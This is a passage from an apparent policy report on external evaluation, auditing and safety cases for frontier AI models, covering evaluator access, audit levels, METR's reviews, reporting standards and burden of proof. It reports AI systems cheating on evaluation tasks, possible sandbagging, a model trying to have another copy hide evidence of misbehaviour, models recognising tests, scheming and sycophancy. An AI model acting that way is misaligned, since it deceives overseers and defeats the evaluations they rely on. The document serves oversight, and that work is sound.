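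AL2 lets evaluators see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With black-box access, they would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see a reply that the model gives once in 10,000 times. If they already have the text of that reply, they can use the word probabilities to calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear. They therefore need far fewer samples for the harmful replies they know about, though the ones nobody has thought of remain a problem.

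The case for AL3 is less certain. White-box methods have worked well on open-weight models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a model with private weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore call AL3 experimental, but consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach.

They match the levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely. They think AL1 is the minimum and suits minor updates, AL2 suits a model with a big jump in ability, and AL3 may be justified when the decision to release depends on the evaluators' results. They concede others could read the Code differently. The European Commission doesn't depend on this reading for its own evaluations, since it can ask for the model's weights.

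All three levels include at least 20 business days of testing. In practice, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with so little time mostly run the tests they already have, because they can't design new ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a run that went wrong. More documents won't help them much, since they don't have time to read them. But during a long test period, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators saw.

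### Why developers limit access

A company that has spent billions on a model has good reason to worry about who looks inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research stolen. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Arranging safe access takes time from security and engineering staff, who are usually busiest just before a release.

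Outside testers can also cause harm directly. In AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise, open internet access and disabled filters made the test more informative, but they also enabled an attack on a real software project.

Evaluators can work through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or in a monitored room at its offices. The developer can give them accounts that expire, record which files they open and split the work so that no one person sees everything. One employee can be the contact for all questions, which saves other staff time. Many of these measures come from other industries. Companies take similar precautions when they let a possible buyer inspect confidential records before a merger.

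The evaluator's tests should be protected as well as the developer's secrets, because a developer that sees the tests can train its next model on them. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

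Confidentiality agreements are quicker to arrange and probably deter most leaks, but they may prevent the public, and sometimes the regulator, from ever learning what the evaluator found.

### Four levels of audit

Access to a model doesn't show how its developer behaves. Brundage and colleagues propose *frontier AI auditing*, in which independent experts use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and how it decides on releases.

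Testing a single product can give an accurate but misleading result. A company may release a well-guarded chatbot while its own staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. It may change a filter the week after the audit. Or it may protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

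The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | A finding it could support | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box tests of one system; written statements from the company; a few interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
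| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box tests; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; records of all computing; constant monitoring; the right to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
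| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by separate teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody knows about |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties. Their employers could also benefit from a larger market for audits.

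The biggest change for a regulator comes between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads the records behind its decisions, so they could find the engineer's 30 successes on the practice server if that run is in the sample. But AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so a good AAL-2 report shouldn't do much to reassure a regulator who suspects deception.

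An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and the finding to lapse when these change materially. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, so the company would not benefit from withholding information. Financial auditors already have rules of this kind.

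### Checking a company against its own framework

In a third-party *compliance review*, which is narrower than a full audit, the reviewer checks whether a company did what its own safety framework promised. Suppose the framework requires a hacking test before every release, and approval from a senior committee if the model succeeds more than 15% of the time. The reviewer compares the dates of the test and the release, reads the committee's minutes and interviews the people who ran the test. If the company released the model on 3 March but finished the test on 9 March, it broke its promise regardless of the score.

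Most of this work requires documents and interviews rather than access to the model's internals, so it threatens the company's most valuable secrets less. The reviewer doesn't have to decide how dangerous a model is, which makes the verdict more predictable. In California, where a company can be fined for violating its own framework, a review could also give officials evidence that summaries of risk assessments don't provide.

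The weakness is that the company wrote the framework it is reviewed against. Vague promises are harder to break, as under California's law, so a careless company can get a cleaner report than a careful one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets organisations keep their commitments in form but not in substance. They propose that auditors compare a company with regulations and good industry practice as well as its own policies.

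A compliance review can still establish whether the safety file includes every relevant result, which more testing can't do. But this works only if the framework requires the company to log all its test runs, including abandoned ones and side experiments. Otherwise, the company might leave out the 30 successes and still comply fully with the framework. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could do a full audit or a much narrower review, and the label "audited" won't show which.

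### METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR's work with OpenAI shows how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. METR had also tested o3, but it could not see the model's internal reasoning and so could not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A low score from METR was therefore weaker support for OpenAI's conclusion than it appeared.

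METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped to establish that it was probably not deliberately underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a written "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues.

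Written assurances take little effort to give and reveal little that a rival could copy. They can settle questions that no outside test could answer, such as whether the company trained a model in a way that would make its written reasoning unreliable. They also leave a record, and a company that gives a false answer risks more than one that leaves something out, especially where the law punishes misleading statements, as in the EU. But an honest answer can be wrong if the person who gives it doesn't know about an engineer's side experiment.

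Readers of METR's GPT-5 report can't judge the assurances for themselves, because the published version leaves out details and specific wording of the checklist. Lucas Sato of METR listed this among the redactions in a LessWrong comment and said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but a regulator would want to know the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances. For example, "we searched our records and found no higher internal score" is a much stronger assurance than "we know of no higher internal score", because it says that OpenAI looked.

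By June 2026 METR had better access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting the model up and updated answers to a questionnaire. It tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task (measured by how long the task takes a person) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

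| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but when its own test failed, METR, the outside evaluator, relied partly on the developer's figures.

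OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including cases in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would be more worried that they had learned to avoid detection, and it thinks only deep access to the company's internal systems could show whether they had. A regulator who saw only test scores would probably take the same drop in misbehaviour as good news.

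### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

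Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot that covered several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR removed some details that supported its main claims, without always mentioning this in the text. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It also offered them a "silent exit" option, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design. Some companies might not have taken part without such terms, but a company with bad news to hide could have found the exit attractive.

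*Total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had just run a similar process, complains that outside evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish. A regulator could instead require the developer to justify each redaction and to give the regulator the unredacted version.

METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists there, 12 were partnerships with the developer. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it.

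Commercial auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they examine pays them. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally would get about 17% of its income from each.

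The usual precautions include publishing financial ties, banning auditors from also selling advice to the same client, and making staff wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand these models, because they have worked for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists contribute if they disclose theirs. They would also create a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

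### Public testers and their governments

A government laboratory doesn't need fees from developers, but it may need their consent, and it can come under political pressure. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI had typically tested such models before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies not to share these with the British until US authorities had tested them. This was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

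Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request was meant to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious concern if a model can find software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. But holding the models back meant that AISI, one of the most experienced public testers, could not warn of a problem before millions of people had access. AISI could still test the models after release, but the filters and usage limits on customers' versions make it harder to measure what a model can do.

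The White House reversed its request within three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies may again share models early with AISI, but the episode showed that a foreign government can quickly interrupt a testing programme that depends on voluntary access.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also had troubles. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information. In November an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quoted former officials as saying that the White House had asked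 CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. Both could be right. Outsiders are unlikely to notice any interference unless the agency publishes its results.

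Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The auditing proposal puts the price of an AAL-2 audit at roughly $1 million or more, so the whole budget would pay for ten audits at most and leave nothing for research or for testing models from abroad. Government testers don't pay commercial rates, so this only indicates the scale. But several leading developers release models every few months, and an agency of that size has to choose which models to examine closely. The call for a safety unit of 100 people suggests that the EU's AI Office has a similar difficulty.

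Another part of the US government, the National Security Agency, has more resources but less outside scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside has the role or the expertise to catch a mistake, because the agency's director both sets and applies the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their review would add time, but it would let qualified people question the threshold without publishing it. The centres would not be independent of the government, however, since the Defense Department pays for much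 of their work.

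## Judging whether the evidence is enough

However much a developer discloses, somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports its claim. Every step from a test score to a statement about safety depends on assumptions, which developers often leave unstated. A regulator can make the developer write them down and can also ask reviewers to look for reasons the claim might be false.

### Declare and Justify

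Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend each one. They first describe how developers test an existing model. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design *proxy tasks* to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do these proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer responds, for example by not releasing it. If it fails, the developer concludes that it is probably safe to release.

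That conclusion depends on three assumptions, which are easier to justify when the danger is that a person will misuse the model than when it is that the model might act on its own.

| Assumption | What would justify it for misuse | Why it is harder if the model acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators considered every relevant way to cause harm | Evaluators, perhaps with outside experts, can find every method that malicious people would find | The model may notice methods that people don't |
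| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | Evaluators understand the danger as well as the attackers do | The model may succeed by a route that doesn't need the tested skill |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Evaluators can retrain a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access | Evaluators must get close to the model's true limit, and it may underperform on purpose |

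A developer might argue that its model can't break into a company's network because it failed to take over a practice server. This argument holds only if every way into the network requires the skill that the server tests. If the model can talk an employee into revealing a password, it may not need that skill, so its failure on the server is weak evidence.

Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous. Some models may be unsafe even to create, because thieves could steal them or they could break out of their containment. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so developers test today's models for *precursor capabilities*, skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has better precautions. Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in this procedure:

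- **The developer has considered every danger relevant to the next model.** This may become justifiable for misuse, but the study of such threats is too immature now. For models acting alone, they consider it infeasible.
- **The proxy tasks measure the precursors.** The difficulties are much the same as for existing models.
- **The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursors.** A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code, but nobody can rigorously show that abilities arrive in a particular order.
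- **The evaluators drew out the precursors fully.** This is again about as hard as for existing models.
- **The precursors appear early enough.** Developers need time to catch them before further training produces the dangerous ability. Nobody can predict how large that gap will be, and both abilities may appear together.
- **The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable.** This includes computing power, data and training methods. It may be feasible if developers report honestly.
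- **The forecasts are accurate.** A good track record would help to justify this, but none exists, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

Under the proposal, the developer publishes its assumptions and justifications unless this would give criminals new ideas, and outside experts assess them. The law could then halt development and some releases if the evaluations show a high enough probability of danger, or if the experts find the justifications missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Developers should keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, but couldn't use the results to argue that a model is safe.

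Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore stop every developer of high-risk systems, including the most careful, and better testing would not allow any of them to resume. A supporter can answer that this is the right result, because being more careful than a competitor doesn't make a model safe if no developer can tell whether its next model will be dangerous. The disagreement is then about how much would be lost in a halt and how bad a mistake could be, which no evaluation can settle.

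The objection is weaker for existing models and human misuse, where all three assumptions may be justifiable. A developer that can't show it drew out a model's full ability can also assume the model could cause harm and argue that its safeguards would prevent it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such *control* arguments from *inability* arguments, which claim that the model lacks the ability to cause harm. Several companies made roughly this kind of control argument in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The developer then has to justify assumptions about how well its safeguards work instead.

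Even a single score depends on assumptions. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, which skills the questions require, and which conditions they varied or held fixed. In their experiments, one small model answered two sets of questions equally accurately, but a method that adjusted for question difficulty estimated its ability as lower on the easier set. Some researchers prefer a quick benchmark that works well enough in practice. Jo and Wilson accept this for day-to-day development, but warn that people can misread the scores when they reuse them for another purpose. This risk applies to a regulator who relies on a score from a developer's announcement.

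### Looking for reasons a claim could be false

A developer that lists its own assumptions may overlook the weakest one. Reviewers of safety cases therefore search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning that connects them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes this search central to its method for building and checking safety cases.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a defended network because it failed to break into the practice server. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that a customer has used the model to break into a defended network. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the scaffold crashing repeatedly during the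 test. An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. In this case, the server has one known vulnerability, and a model that can't exploit it may be able to exploit others.

The reviewer records each doubt and whether anyone has answered it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a record for a sample case about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp. Three of its entries are:

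| Part of the case | Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall claim, with a target of 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the target or assessed confidence in it | Open | Moderate |
| "All residual risks identified" | Using the agents may change how employees behave, in ways nobody can foresee | Open; more evidence can't settle it | High |
| Limits on use by the safety and cybersecurity teams | Forbidden use may go undetected | Open; monitoring might solve it | Moderate |

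This is more useful than a list of complaints because it separates doubts the developer can resolve with more work from doubts that somebody must decide whether to accept.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic *situational awareness*, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how it is being used. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these.

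The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases one change got past ordinary checks. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A model could make the same kind of change on purpose, so these cases are relevant to DeepMind's argument about deliberate sabotage even though both were accidents.

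They also asked how strongly the tests supported the claim. They found moderate support that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and it was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some of its own doubts and said the argument would still hold in the near future, but it had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable.

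The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on release or had meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. Their review is a good reason not to base a release decision on that argument, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The review took six people about a day a week for three months, which is a long time when companies release models every few months. The reviewers spent part of that time reconstructing information that DeepMind hadn't published. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. They recommend that reviewers write their own list of ways the model could cause harm before reading the developer's.

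METR's reviews of Anthropic involved more exchange with the developer. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews with an explanation of how they differed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different Anthropic argument, about AI taking over AI research. METR doubted Anthropic's survey evidence because its own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, so showing that full automation is far off wouldn't remove the risk. More surveys might settle the first objection, but Anthropic would have to change its argument to answer the second.

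Reviewers and developers won't always agree. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* came out in 2025 with an internal review and one from METR. The team that wrote the report didn't accept every criticism, but thought more time might have resolved some disagreements. Publishing the reviews at least let readers see where the two sides differed.

It is tempting to turn the remaining doubts into one number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a safety case about hacking, which had seven parts that all had to hold. If the doubts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven, so reaching 95% requires about 99.3% confidence in each part:

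$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence falls to about 70%. A developer could raise that figure by finding several independent arguments for the same claim. But the group found it very hard to justify the individual percentages, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case learned more from discussing the evidence than from scoring it. A regulator will probably find a list of open doubts, ranked by severity, more useful than a single percentage.

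### Reporting standards and what they certify

Reviewers can't find flaws in a test that the developer hasn't described. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover the danger each test addresses, how it was written and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, comparisons with humans, and the developer's conclusions.

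A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion. For elicitation, half credit requires a list of the methods and tools. Full credit also requires details such as how the testers designed the prompts and how much computing power they allowed. A developer can keep dangerous details out of the report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise the tests only if the report gets full credit on every criterion.

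The companies' reports used to fall well short of that. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23 of the criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a description of a result that would have overturned its conclusion. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies had not broken any promise to follow it. The reports were also among the most detailed available at the time.

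STREAM is a checklist, and McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key, and by removing criteria that would not clearly inform a reader. A developer can still write its report to score well, but it usually has to disclose something useful to do so, whereas it can train a model to pass a known test without disclosing anything useful.

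One STREAM criterion, for example, is whether the report states how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A developer that reports "about four hours" gets full credit for disclosing it, even though four hours is much too short and gives the regulator good reason to distrust the developer's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, and they warn against using STREAM to decide whether a model is safe. A company could still advertise "28 out of 28", and customers could mistake it for a safety rating.

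Other reporting guidelines are looser. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, supports flexible report templates because rigid ones may encourage gaming. However, looser guidance makes it harder for a regulator to prove that a company has left something out. The ISED paper also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which is not among STREAM's criteria.

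### Five warning signs

A regulator can spot some weaknesses before it starts a full review:

| Warning sign | Question to ask the developer |
|---|---|
| No stated claim | What exactly does this evidence show, and for which uses? |
| Empty risk categories | Why do you think this risk is acceptable if you haven't tested for it? |
| No account of elicitation | What did your testers try, and what might an attacker try that they didn't? |
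| No human comparison | How would a novice and an expert score on the same test? |
| No result that would have changed the conclusion | What score would have stopped you from releasing the model? |

The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why a human comparison matters. DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough, partly because the experts took a harder version of one test.

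A developer can explain away almost any score if nobody decides beforehand which result would be alarming. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer registers its interpretation with an outside body before the test. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them and would lead to more testing.

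Each of these signs may have an innocent explanation. For example, export controls can make it very hard to recruit people for a test that contains sensitive knowledge. In that case, the developer can explain the problem and ask a panel of experts what score would worry them.

### A file with no failures

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives at most one harmful reply in 10,000 requests. In its safety file, the developer reports no harmful replies to 520 prompts. The prompts cover five of the eight risk categories on the regulator's list, and the developer ran them only with the safeguards on. In 12% of the transcripts, the chatbot wrote that it might be in a test.

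The sample is far too small for the claim. Even if every prompt counts as a separate trial, 520 clean replies give a 95% upper bound of about 0.57%, and the claimed limit is 0.01%:

$$\frac{0.57\%}{0.01\%} \approx 57$$

The evidence therefore supports only an upper limit on the harmful-reply rate that is about 57 times the claimed rate. A model that gave a harmful reply to one request in 200, which is 50 times the claimed rate, would have about a 7% chance of producing the same perfect result. To support its claim in this way, the developer would need roughly 30,000 prompts with no harmful replies.

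The 0.57% bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. If the developer divided the prompts equally, each of the five categories has 104, and the bound for any one category is about 2.8%. The test provides no evidence about the three missing categories. Even if only one request in 1,000 falls into those three, harmful replies to a tenth of those requests would alone reach the limit of one in 10,000.

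Testing a model with its safeguards on makes sense for a claim about what customers will receive. But the regulator can't tell what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, or whether the claim is meant to cover people who try to.

About 62 of the 520 transcripts contain remarks about testing. Leaving those out raises the bound only slightly, to 0.65%. The larger worry is that the model may have recognised the test in other transcripts without mentioning it, and behaved better as a result. The file contains no evidence that this happened. Comparing the transcripts with and without remarks won't help, because the model gave no harmful replies in either group.

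The developer also hasn't explained why one in 10,000 is acceptable, a question that was also left open in the RobotCorp case. If the chatbot receives ten million requests a day, the claim allows 1,000 harmful replies a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, which the claim doesn't specify.

The regulator shouldn't accept the claim based on this file, but it has no grounds to call the model unsafe, since the tests produced no harmful reply. A model exactly at the claimed limit and one ten times worse would both probably pass all 520 prompts, so the result does little to distinguish them. The regulator should find the evidence insufficient because the tests left out some categories, used a small sample and didn't cover the version without safeguards, and because the model may have recognized the test.

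The file does support the narrower conclusion that, with its safeguards on, the model probably gives harmful replies to fewer than about 0.6% of requests like those in the test, provided that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. If the developer had claimed only a rate below 1% for the five tested categories combined, 520 independent prompts would have been enough, although the doubt about whether the model recognized the test would remain. The model would have passed a fixed-test standard that required no harmful replies to these 520 prompts.

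### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, when the test results were good but some testers were uneasy. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

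OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the decision. Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the new and old versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

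OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users.

The favourable A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on them. OpenAI thinks this training, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

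OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how often testers have similar feelings about updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would delay many good updates. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and looked for a test that measured it.

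OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

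## Deciding what to do when the evidence falls short

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it ran the service itself and the problem showed up within days. A regulator with inconclusive evidence may have neither advantage, so it needs a rule for what happens to the model in the meantime. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when neither side can prove its case. A model with an unresolved risk stays off the market if the developer has the burden, but can be sold if the government has it.

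### Who has to prove what

US drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug without approval, and the applicant must submit full reports of its tests of safety and effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a drug if the tests show it is unsafe, if they don't show it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. A federal court quoted these grounds in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*.

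A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. To block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but critics point out that the draft doesn't require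 it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The two defaults give opposite results for the chatbot whose developer submitted 520 clean prompts. A regulator applying the drug standard would have to refuse it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have no case to take to court, because the file contains no evidence of danger.

One good reason to make the government prove its case is that it could use the power to stop a product worth billions to punish a company that has annoyed the president. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft on these grounds. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangers at work, but also to apply a meaningful standard. Another reason is that nobody can prove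 a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, so a regulator that demanded such proof would approve either nothing or the companies it liked.

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that only the developer can run more tests on an unreleased model. If the government has to prove danger, the developer benefits from skipping tests, because each one skipped leaves the government with less evidence to show a court. A developer that has to prove safety weakens its own application by skipping tests. Mowshowitz adds that some AI disasters would be irreversible, unlike most accidents at work, and that even workplace safety law allows a court to issue a temporary order without warning the employer. On this view, the government should block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, and the company should be able to get to court quickly. Requiring the danger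 to be "imminent" is a particular problem, since the best evidence that a catastrophe is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it.

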